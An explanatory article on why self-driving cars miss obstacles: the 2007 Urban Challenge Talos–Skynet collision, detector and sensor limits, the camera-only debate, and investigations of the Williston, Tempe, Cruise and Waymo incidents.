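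Talos's planner accepted only paths that ended in a safe stop. About 0.55 seconds before the impact, Skynet moved forward and closed the gap, leaving no such path. The planner was designed to respond by braking as hard as possible while keeping the steering from the last valid path, so Talos continued its right turn into Skynet. DARPA sent a pause command 0.15 seconds after the planner ran out of valid paths, but Talos was still moving at 1.5 metres per second when the cars touched.

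The cars had more open space around them than the lane rules allowed them to use. Both teams had tuned their cars to get into a lane quickly, because one qualifying course made them merge into heavy traffic between concrete barriers. The road where they collided was one-way, so there was no oncoming traffic to avoid. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that a planner should rank its rules in an emergency and cross a lane boundary if that prevents a collision. The planner would need good information about the road, since crossing the same line on a two-way street could cause a worse crash.

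### Was it just a bug?

Talos ended up beside Skynet because a bug made its software map a lane too wide. The map gave each area a penalty for driving there, low in lanes and high elsewhere. Neighbouring lanes often had a thin strip of high penalty between them, which the software smoothed away. On the approach to the junction, two lanes merged into one. The software correctly stopped drawing the left lane but kept smoothing the ground beside the right one, which made the right lane 3 metres too wide. Talos used the extra width to drive round Skynet's chase car as if it were parked at the roadside. Without the bug, Talos would have queued behind the chase car.

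Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors and say that all except the map error reflect hard trade-offs. Correcting the map would have prevented this collision, but an earlier one suggests that the problems went beyond an ordinary programming error. About an hour and a half before, Talos had hit another car in an open area where there were no lanes to draw.

That car was Caroline, a Volkswagen entered by the German team CarOLO. Talos was heading for the exit of the area, with a fence on its left and Caroline ahead of it. Caroline stood still, then drove slowly towards Talos. The MIT software treated Caroline as a static object and planned a path round it to the left. Each time it detected Caroline in a new position, it planned another path on the same side. Caroline was also trying to get past by pulling to its own right, which took it towards the same gap because the cars were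 facing each other. Talos braked too late to avoid a collision.

The speed threshold also played a part later in the race, when Talos turned left in front of the University of Pennsylvania's car, Ben. Ben was creeping forward after a stop, so Talos's software classed it as static and Talos kept going, but the cars did not touch. In another encounter, Virginia Tech's car, Odin, moved off faster, and Talos's software predicted its motion, so Talos braked and steered away. Fletcher and colleagues found seven collisions or close calls between robots in the final, five of which involved Talos. The threshold contributed to both collisions and at least one of the close calls, which supports their view that the problem was more fundamental than the map.

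Other accounts of the race disagree about the number of collisions. The Boss team's paper mentions only one collision between vehicles, which caused no damage. DARPA calls the Cornell–MIT contact the "first true accident of the day", which also leaves out Caroline's collision. MIT News' *MIT finishes fourth in DARPA challenge for robotic vehicles* counts two, and reports that the first seriously damaged the German car and put it out of the race. The higher count is more credible because Fletcher and colleagues compiled their list from the race webcast and the cars' logs.

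According to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007), DARPA's director said that officials had not determined who was at fault for the contact between Skynet and Talos. MIT News reports that the organisers called it a "no-fault accident".

The underlying trade-off resembles the one in a modern detector between missing real obstacles and reporting phantom ones. Cornell's software settled on one way of grouping its measurements, which sometimes produced phantom obstacles. MIT's software reported movement only when the evidence was strong, so it missed slow vehicles. With a threshold below 1.5 metres per second, Talos's software could have classed Skynet as moving. But it would also have classed more walls and barriers as traffic, each with a no-go area in front of it, and Talos would have braked for vehicles that did not exist.

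MIT had little warning of the problem from its tests. The team's simulator could run one robot among traffic vehicles that followed fixed routes. Leonard and colleagues had considered running copies of Talos against each other but ran out of time, and later wrote that doing so would have been quite useful. Talos had coped well with human drivers in the qualifying rounds, but human drivers seldom stop in a clear junction, reverse, and set off again while another car is passing.

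### Why a human driver used the kerb

After the race, the researchers ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded camera images to see whether recognising Skynet as a vehicle would have helped. It detected both Skynet and the chase car, but only in a fraction of the frames. It also mistook trees and background clutter for vehicles. The software could not easily rule out these false detections by their position, because the junction had no lane markings. Intermittent detections might still have been enough for Talos to keep a buffer zone around Skynet.

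Even a perfect detector would not have shown that Skynet was about to move. Skynet stood in much the same position as the parked cars that Talos had driven past in qualifying, and the detector would have correctly labelled them all "vehicle".

About an hour into the race, a person handled a similar situation differently. Skynet had pulled out to pass a queue and could not get back into its lane, so it waited on the wrong side of the road. DARPA paused it when Ben came the other way. Ben got past, and the driver of Ben's chase car then mounted the kerb to go round Skynet, although Ben's passage had shown that there was enough room on the road. Fletcher and colleagues explain that people prefer never to drive into the path of an occupied vehicle, even a stationary one. The chase driver left room in case Skynet moved, whereas Talos's software gave a stationary car no more room than a concrete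 barrier.

People also look for signs of what another driver intends. DARPA's traffic drivers were unnerved that they could not make eye contact with the robots, so they watched the robots' front wheels instead. Fletcher and colleagues propose that automated cars could broadcast their intentions by radio, though they note that many vehicles would lack the equipment and some would send wrong data. A broadcast might not have given Talos much notice of Skynet's move, because Skynet was waiting on a timer until a chance change in its lidar data released it. But the broadcast could at least have identified Skynet as a vehicle trying to turn.

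## Why do trained detectors miss unfamiliar objects?

After the Urban Challenge, developers handed much of perception over to machine learning, as Boss's team had suggested. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, first relied on many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turns green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). It has since moved to fewer, larger models. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the reason is that the data, rather than "brittle human priors", should determine what is relevant.

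A trained detector is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. People draw boxes around the objects in a large set of recordings and label each box. A training program runs the network on the recordings and computes a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the labels. It adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Nobody has to write down what a barrel looks like, and a car with such a detector would not have to wait behind one the way Boss did.

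People still decide what the software can report, because they choose the labels. Most of these networks are closed-set detectors, which can only assign an object one of those labels. Boss's grid map was cruder, but it marked anything that stood up from the ground, and a closed-set detector has no equivalent way to mark objects outside its labels. Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* that such detectors often cannot register that an unknown object is present.

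### Sharing out 100%

For each candidate object, the network computes one score per class. The usual way to turn the scores into probabilities is the softmax function. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) gives it as

*p*(*j*) = exp(*o*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*o*ᵢ),

where *o*ⱼ is the score for class *j* and the sum runs over all the classes. Every term is positive, and the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose a classifier has been trained to recognise only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and the object in front of it is a mattress. It gives the object scores of 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist. The software converts these scores to probabilities by taking their exponentials, about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their total. After rounding, it reports a 94% probability of a car, 5% of a pedestrian and 2% of a cyclist. It can't assign any probability to a mattress because that isn't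 one of its categories.

Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so the probabilities also don't show how weak the evidence was. If the scores had been −6, −9 and −10, the probabilities would have been the same, because subtracting 10 from every score divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. A mattress can therefore be confidently labelled a car even if it looks very little like one, as long as it looks even less like the other two classes.

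*GIM* (2020) shows this with a network trained on three classes of points. When the researchers gave it points from a fourth class, it assigned them to one of the three with high confidence. The network had learned the boundaries between the classes, but not how far each class extends. A detector that learns this way labels everything on the car side of a boundary as a car, however different it is from the cars in the training data.

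A detector's confidence can rise as inputs get further from its training examples. With two classes, the probability of the winning class is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), where *g* is the gap between the scores. In the network's final layer, *g* is proportional to the input's distance from the boundary between the classes. An input with a gap of 3 gets a probability of 95%, and one twice as far from the boundary has a gap of 6 and gets 99.8%. The second input gets the higher probability even if it is further from every training example.

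This undermines the earlier rule for setting a detector's threshold, which works only if the software's confidence matches the real probability that the object is there. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) recorded the average confidence of a network's wrong answers and concluded that softmax probability is misleading "when viewed in isolation". Comparing it with other scores can still give some information, and several methods for flagging unknown objects start from that comparison.

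### How an object becomes background

Unlike the classifier in the example, a real detector can label part of an image as background. Its designers add this class because the detector examines many regions of an image, most of which contain only road, sky or buildings. Without it, the detector would have to label every patch of asphalt as a car or some other known object. But the detector can also label an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, as background and discard it.

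During training, a program compares each region of an image with the boxes that people drew. The correct answer is "car" if the region overlaps a labelled car, and "background" if it overlaps no box. Suppose a recording shows a mattress on the hard shoulder that nobody labelled because mattresses were not on the list. The program treats the mattress as background. The usual loss for a region is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the supposedly correct answer. If the network gave background a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. Adjusting the network until background gets 90% reduces the loss to 0.11, but also makes the network more likely to ignore a mattress in the road. *GOOD* (2022) describes how a model trained this way treats objects similar to the unlabelled ones as background when it is in use.

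Careful labelling reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) notes that many objects have no label even in COCO, a widely used image collection with dense annotations. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) explains that unlabelled regions contain a mixture of true background and objects of unknown kinds. The training program cannot distinguish between the two.

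Instead of using softmax, some detectors give each class its own yes-or-no score, so the scores need not add up to 1. The mattress may then score low for every class, which is more accurate. But the software discards low-scoring boxes, so the data sent to the planner still shows an empty lane.

Giving an object the wrong label is often safer than treating it as background, which leaves the planner with no obstacle to steer round. If the software labels a mattress as a car, it may predict the wrong movement, but the planner can still try to avoid it.

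### Rare classes on the list

A detector can get little training on a class even when that class is on its list of objects to recognise. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO-3D*, give construction workers as an example, and *SemLT3D* (2026) adds children, pushchairs and emergency vehicles. All of these are familiar to people but uncommon in recordings of ordinary traffic.

If a training set has 100,000 labelled objects and 50 of them are pushchairs, a network that got every pushchair wrong and everything else right would be 99.95% accurate. Training reduces the average loss, and a slight improvement on cars would reduce it much more than learning to recognise pushchairs.

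*LTDA-Drive* (2025) describes two standard remedies. Engineers can show the network the rare examples more often, or make mistakes on rare classes count for more in the loss. Either would give the 50 pushchairs more weight in training without adding any new ones. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies the deeper problem as the wide variation in how rare classes look, little of which the available examples cover. A network could learn those particular pushchairs thoroughly and still miss one with a rain cover.

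To detect rare objects better, newer methods add examples or knowledge from elsewhere. *LTDA-Drive* uses generative models to replace common objects in driving scenes with rare ones. Lee and colleagues generate matching camera images and lidar points, then check that the result has the right meaning and shape. Yang and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi use large image models that have already learned from much broader collections. All three methods improved detection of rare classes on recorded driving data. However, they only help with classes that someone has listed in advance, such as pushchairs, so detecting unlisted objects needs a different approach.

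### Radar and stationary objects

A network cannot use a reading that the sensor never took or that a filter removed first, however well it is trained. For years, for example, radar filters deliberately removed readings of stationary objects.

Radar measures speed from the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off something approaching or receding. Software then corrects for the car's own motion. A car driving at 29 metres per second approaches a stopped lorry and the bridge behind it at the same speed, so after the correction both have a speed of zero. *Super Cruise for everyone* (2018) explains that early radar cruise control could not easily tell them apart by position either, because radar has low angular resolution. The makers therefore had the system ignore anything that wasn't moving.

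Engineers had a good reason to ignore stationary radar returns. On highways, most of these come from signs and overpasses, and Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) notes that reacting to all of them would cause repeated phantom braking. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021), which tests a way of removing false radar readings, leaves out stationary readings because it is impossible to tell whether they are reflections from the ground. The engineers of the Ford-led truck had the same difficulty in 2007, when they switched off their front radars.

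Talos also classed slow objects as static, but it kept them on its map as obstacles. A radar filter of this kind deletes them, so the cameras have to find a stopped vehicle. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering links numerous crashes into stopped emergency vehicles to the inconsistency of Tesla's cameras. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an early crash into such a vehicle in *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*.

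Many systems apply a second filter that removes weak reflections. *SAFERad* (2025) describes this as a suitable way to avoid false positives, because weak reflections are less likely to come from a real object. But objects made of wood and plastic also reflect radar weakly. Newer imaging radar measures position much more finely. Waymo reports that its latest version tracks the size of objects as well as their distance and speed, which should make it easier to distinguish a lorry from a bridge.

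### How much of a small object can a lidar detect?

Lidar measures the position of stationary objects directly, but it scans along separate lines, and a small, distant object can fit almost entirely between them.

Take a car travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second. Allow the system half a second to react and assume that it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance it needs is

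29 × 0.5 + 29²/(2 × 6) ≈ 14.5 + 70 ≈ 85 metres.

If the lidar's lines are 0.1 degrees apart, they are about 15 centimetres apart at 85 metres. At that distance, one or two lines will hit an object 20 centimetres tall, such as a piece of timber, depending on where the lines fall.

The software may then remove those few points along with the road surface. Buerkle and colleagues' program, for example, treats slopes under about 5 degrees as road. Suppose the lidar sits 2 metres above the road and a single line hits the timber 10 centimetres up. The line below it reaches the road about 2 metres in front of the timber. The slope between the two points is 10 centimetres over 2 metres, or about 3 degrees, so the program treats the timber as road.

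Buerkle and colleagues did not test objects this far away, so this is a calculation. A moving car also gets new chances to detect the object, because its lines fall in slightly different places on each scan, but it can't wait long. If the software needed five lines on the object, the car would have to be within about 23 metres, where it could stop in time only at 31 mph or less.

If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 120 metres to stop. At that distance the timber spans slightly less than 0.1 degrees, so it can fall between two scan lines and return no points.

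### Cameras in poor light

Cameras sample far more finely. A camera that spreads 4,000 pixels across 60 degrees has a pixel every 0.015 degrees, so the timber at 85 metres would be nine pixels tall. But each pixel records only brightness and colour, so the software has to infer the distance. It can separate the object from the road only if the two look different, and a dark tyre on dark asphalt may barely change the image.

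A camera also depends on external light. In darkness it collects too little, and the image becomes grainy. In direct sun, pixels can reach their maximum value, so a bright road and a white lorry produce the same number. Dust and fog scatter light and reduce the contrast of objects behind them. Taylor and colleagues showed in night-time tests that these conditions affect familiar objects too.

Hardware can reduce these limitations. Waymo's newest cameras record detail in deep shadow even while headlights shine into the lens, and the car has systems to clean them. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so darkness and glare don't affect them much.

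### When sensors disagree

Cars with several kinds of sensor need a way to combine their detections. Suppose a camera misses a certain kind of obstacle 10% of the time, a lidar misses it 5% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the software reports an obstacle whenever either sensor detects one, it misses only 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05), but it also reports the false detections from both. If it reports only obstacles that both sensors detect, it removes most of the false detections but misses 14.5% of the real obstacles, more than either sensor alone.

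However, camera and lidar errors are often related. If engineers train both networks on the same labels, and those labels don't include mattresses, both will classify a mattress as background. Adding a sensor then gives less protection than multiplying the error rates suggests.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues against combining different types of sensor because they can disagree. Electrek (2025) quotes him as writing that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", and he asks which should be trusted when they contradict the camera. No one sensor should always take priority. Boss's lidar was wrong about dust, but Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has shown a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera recorded almost nothing while the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside.

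A modern system doesn't have to choose one sensor over another, though. In Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Dolgov explains that each kind of sensor has its own encoder, a network that converts its raw readings into a form the others can share. The system combines the converted readings before it decides what is there. Training can then teach it to rely on lidar in the dark and on cameras for the colour of a traffic light. This answers much of Musk's objection, but the system still has little basis for weighing the sensors when they conflict in a way that was rare in its training data, and unusual hazards are likely to cause such conflicts.

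### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras to detect what is on the road. Its best argument is that people drive with their eyes, so the necessary information must be in the images. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said in January 2026 that self-driving "is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", as New India Abroad reported. If he is right, money spent on lidar would be better spent on training. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on millions of cars, which can then record rare events for training. That cost advantage is shrinking. Electrek, which is critical of Tesla, had heard that Waymo was close to a complete car for about $60,000, and put the remaining gap at roughly $20,000.

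Tesla's strongest evidence comes from its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In *Article 39*, a submission for regulatory approval in Europe, Tesla reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with the system in 2025. Major collisions were 40 to 69% less frequent, depending on the type of road, than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on. But Tesla says it could not control for weather, lighting or traffic, and drivers may prefer to take over when visibility is poor. A person also supervised the system throughout, so if the cameras missed a ladder and the driver braked, the miss would not appear as a collision.

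Waymo's Dolgov accepted part of Tesla's case in August 2026, saying that cameras alone are a reasonable choice for driver assistance, or for roughly matching a human driver. But he thinks cars with nobody at the wheel must be much safer than people, and argued that for them "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Early progress is a poor guide because each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work. He also cited a Waymo that got a tree branch stuck to its sensors. The wipers could not remove it, but the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

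According to Electrek, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) puts Tesla's driverless total at that time at 380,000 miles, far too few to establish a rate for serious crashes. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figure, an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The sample is small and the two figures may count different kinds of contact, though the comparison looks bad for Tesla.

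None of these records shows the effect of the sensors alone, because Waymo's cars also have detailed maps and a separate program that checks each planned path, and they drive only in chosen areas. Waymo itself has run the closest thing to a direct test. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed. Axios gives no figures, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the result.

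The most specific evidence against relying on cameras comes from the US regulator. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's system was in use in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes reviewed, the software either did not recognise that the cameras' view had deteriorated or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Vehicles are among the most familiar objects to a detector, so training it on more classes of object would not have helped.

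Tesla says it has since solved the glare problem with "direct photon-counting", which it announced in April 2025. According to Tesla's own analysis, a separate update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which cars had that update, and it extended the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), requesting everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Investigators could use those distances to check whether the cameras detect an obstacle while the car still has room to stop, which neither company's crash rates can show.

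## What have crash investigations found?

Crash rates measure how often cars hit things, but they don't explain why. Investigators who obtain a car's logs can establish what the software had detected, how it had labelled it, and what it was planning to do. In the United States, two agencies do most of this work. The NTSB looks for the causes of individual crashes and recommends changes. NHTSA looks for safety defects that affect a whole model or fleet, and can order a recall. The two agencies can reach quite different conclusions about the same crash.

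### Williston, 2016: a lorry from the side

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, controlling its steering and speed. An oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car gave no warning and did not brake. It went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), nothing in the car's data indicated that it had detected the lorry as either a moving or a stationary object.

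The car's software was not designed to recognise a lorry from the side, even though lorries are common. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains that the camera system classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends and did not treat the side of a trailer as a target. The radar software looked for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the Tesla, but the lorry was crossing its path. Automatic emergency braking required both the camera and the radar to detect the vehicle, so a miss by either would prevent automatic braking.

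The failure was therefore in detection, but NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect. None of the dozen manufacturers and several suppliers it asked had designed their emergency braking to brake for crossing vehicles, and by that standard the Tesla had performed as designed. An earlier industry project had tested crashes with crossing vehicles but left them out of scope, partly because braking for those vehicles could cause more false activations.

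The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design contributed to the inattention. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including on this road. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings, and the driver could reset the warning sequence each time by briefly holding the wheel.

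The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to notice and respond to each other. An attentive driver could have made up for what the software missed, so the more serious design failure was in supervision. Tesla relied on the driver to cover the system's known limits, but the system let the driver stop paying attention for minutes at a time.

In September 2016, Tesla released an update that tightened the warnings and disabled automatic steering for an hour after three warnings. Drivers could still use it on any road with adequate lane markings. A year later, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers prevent drivers from using such systems outside the conditions they were built for. The NTSB also investigated a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a crossing lorry.

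### Tempe, 2018: a woman pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no pedestrian crossing at that point.

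Unlike the Tesla in Williston, this car detected the hazard early. Its radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how it interpreted her from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
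|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

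The predicted path changed because the software based it on the object's earlier positions and on a goal that depended on the object's label. If the software labelled something in a traffic lane as a vehicle or a bicycle, it usually predicted that the object would follow the lane. If it labelled something "other", meaning unknown, it assigned no goal and treated the object as stationary.

Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions. It treated the woman as a new object with no history, so it had no evidence that she was moving. MIT's Talos had similarly lost a waiting car's history in 2007, but a gap in detection caused that loss, whereas here the sensors were still detecting the woman.

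As a result, the software alternated between two wrong predictions. Just after each change of label, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist. Her positions alone would have supported a better forecast. In the first 1.7 seconds, she walked from the middle of the turn lanes into the lane next to the car's. Extending that movement in a straight line would have put her in front of the car.

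The design also did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. The software assigned such pedestrians no goal, although it could still predict that they would cross if it consistently labelled them as pedestrians and measured their movement. It never labelled this woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about whether the gap in the design caused the wrong labels. It says so in one passage, but in another it treats labelling and prediction as separate weaknesses. The second account fits the described design better, because the rule about crossings affected where the software expected a pedestrian to go, not whether it labelled someone as a pedestrian.

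Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported meeting jaywalkers, and it trained those operators with motorised dummies that moved into the road. A person pushing a bicycle may have been unusual in the training data, but Uber knew that people crossed mid-block and had prepared its operators for this without preparing its software.

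### Why Uber's car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had classified the woman as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her. By 1.2 seconds, it had reclassified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would be in the car's lane, which left no room to steer round her. The software did not detect an emergency until that point.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to react in the meantime, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

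After the one-second delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. If braking could only reduce the force of the impact, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did so 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The late prediction mattered more than the one-second delay, which has attracted much of the attention. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began and needed 27 metres to stop, even with instant full braking. Uber also limited how fast braking could increase, so the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the time remaining. Without the delay, and braking as hard as Uber's limits allowed, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

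At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped within about 42 metres under the same limits. If the software had predicted by then that she would keep walking, the car could have stopped without an emergency manoeuvre.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally, so its results are probably optimistic. However, a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that a standard XC90 either avoided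 a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

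The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It therefore named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

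Uber had made inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. The operator in the crash had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and research on automation has consistently found that people are bad at monitoring systems that seldom fail.

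A prototype will sometimes mislabel people, and Uber's records contained evidence of other problems with unusual obstacles. One of its cars had earlier hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane. Uber needed other safeguards to prevent such errors from causing a crash, but it had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, limited its own, removed the second operator and seldom supervised the remaining one. The failure in Tempe began with errors in classification, tracking and prediction, and it became fatal because Uber had weakened nearly every safeguard that could have compensated for them.

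Uber changed most of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere on the road. Uber removed the braking delay, let the software brake to soften an unavoidable impact, left Volvo's system on and put two people in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. But Uber had already studied this crash closely, so the result is weak evidence of how the new software would handle an unfamiliar one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

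### Cruise, 2023: a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, traced the second movement to a software error about the first impact. The software tracked the woman's position inaccurately and inferred that something had hit the side of the taxi. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after that kind of collision. A camera on the left side of the taxi recorded her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

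Detection, tracking and scene understanding all failed here. The taxi had just hit something, and a person who had been in front of it was no longer there. A human driver who knew only this would suspect that the person was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The rule for pulling over made the error far more dangerous. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a scrape along the side, but it can kill someone if the software is wrong about where the impact was. Staying put would have blocked a lane for a while. Because moving could do so much more harm, Cruise should have required much stronger evidence before letting a car move after a collision. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary in such cases. Cruise estimated that a similar collision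 with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's own practices contributed greatly to what happened to the company after the crash, though they did not cause the woman's injuries. Its early account to regulators did not make clear that the car had dragged her, and California suspended its driverless permits within weeks. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

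### Waymo's recalls of 2024 and 2025

Nobody was injured in the incidents behind Waymo's first three recalls, which all involved objects that did not fit the software's expectations. Waymo gave NHTSA the following accounts:

| Recall | Incidents | Stated cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 444 cars | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | The software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move | Software update, finished in January 2024 |
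| June 2024, 672 cars | One car hit a utility pole | The software gave the pole a low damage score, and the map showed no hard road edge beside it | Corrected scoring and an updated map |
| May 2025, 1,212 cars | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024 | Older software carried a higher risk of hitting such barriers | Software update, installed across the fleet by late December 2024 |

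The first recall involved a prediction error. A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, and the pickup sat at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A vehicle's orientation usually helps predict where it is going, but this pickup kept facing a different way from the one it was moving. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and another hit it a few minutes later. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistakes, although a single update can also correct the mistakes in every car.

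A self-driving car hit a pole in an alley at 8 mph while pulling over on its way to collect a passenger. The pole stood at road level, with no kerb around it. The software had detected the pole, so a longer-range sensor would not have helped. However, it gave the pole too low a damage score, which is an estimate of how harmful it would be to hit an object. Cars use this score to avoid braking for every leaf or plastic bag. The map was also missing a road edge that would have given the car another reason to stay clear of the pole.

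The stated cause of the gate and chain collisions describes only the outcome, not whether the error was in detection, prediction or planning. The cause may well have differed between barriers. A chain can fall between lidar lines, as a small object on a highway can, but most gates are large enough to return many points. If the software detected a gate and drove into it anyway, the error was in prediction or planning. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after reports that included several of these collisions. It noted that some of the objects were clearly visible and that a competent driver would be expected to avoid them. It closed the case in July 2025, after the recalls.

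Nobody was in the driver's seat in any of these collisions, so poor supervision cannot explain them. The software failed and, in the collision with the pole, so did the map. Waymo did better than Uber in one respect, because it had updated its cars before it filed the first and third recalls. But its cars kept hitting barriers for about two years, and it was partly luck that these collisions happened at low speed with nobody in the way. Waymo's later recalls, over school buses, floods and closed lanes, involved more serious hazards.

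### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Glare and dust can blind a camera, and NHTSA suspects a defect in the Full Self-Driving program that should recognise poor visibility and warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced this program when it began removing radar.

NHTSA opened the case in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. One was a fatal crash on 28 November 2023, which Tesla did not report until 27 June 2024. Tesla began work on an update to the program the next day. That update might have affected only three of the nine crashes, so the problem might remain even if every car had it.

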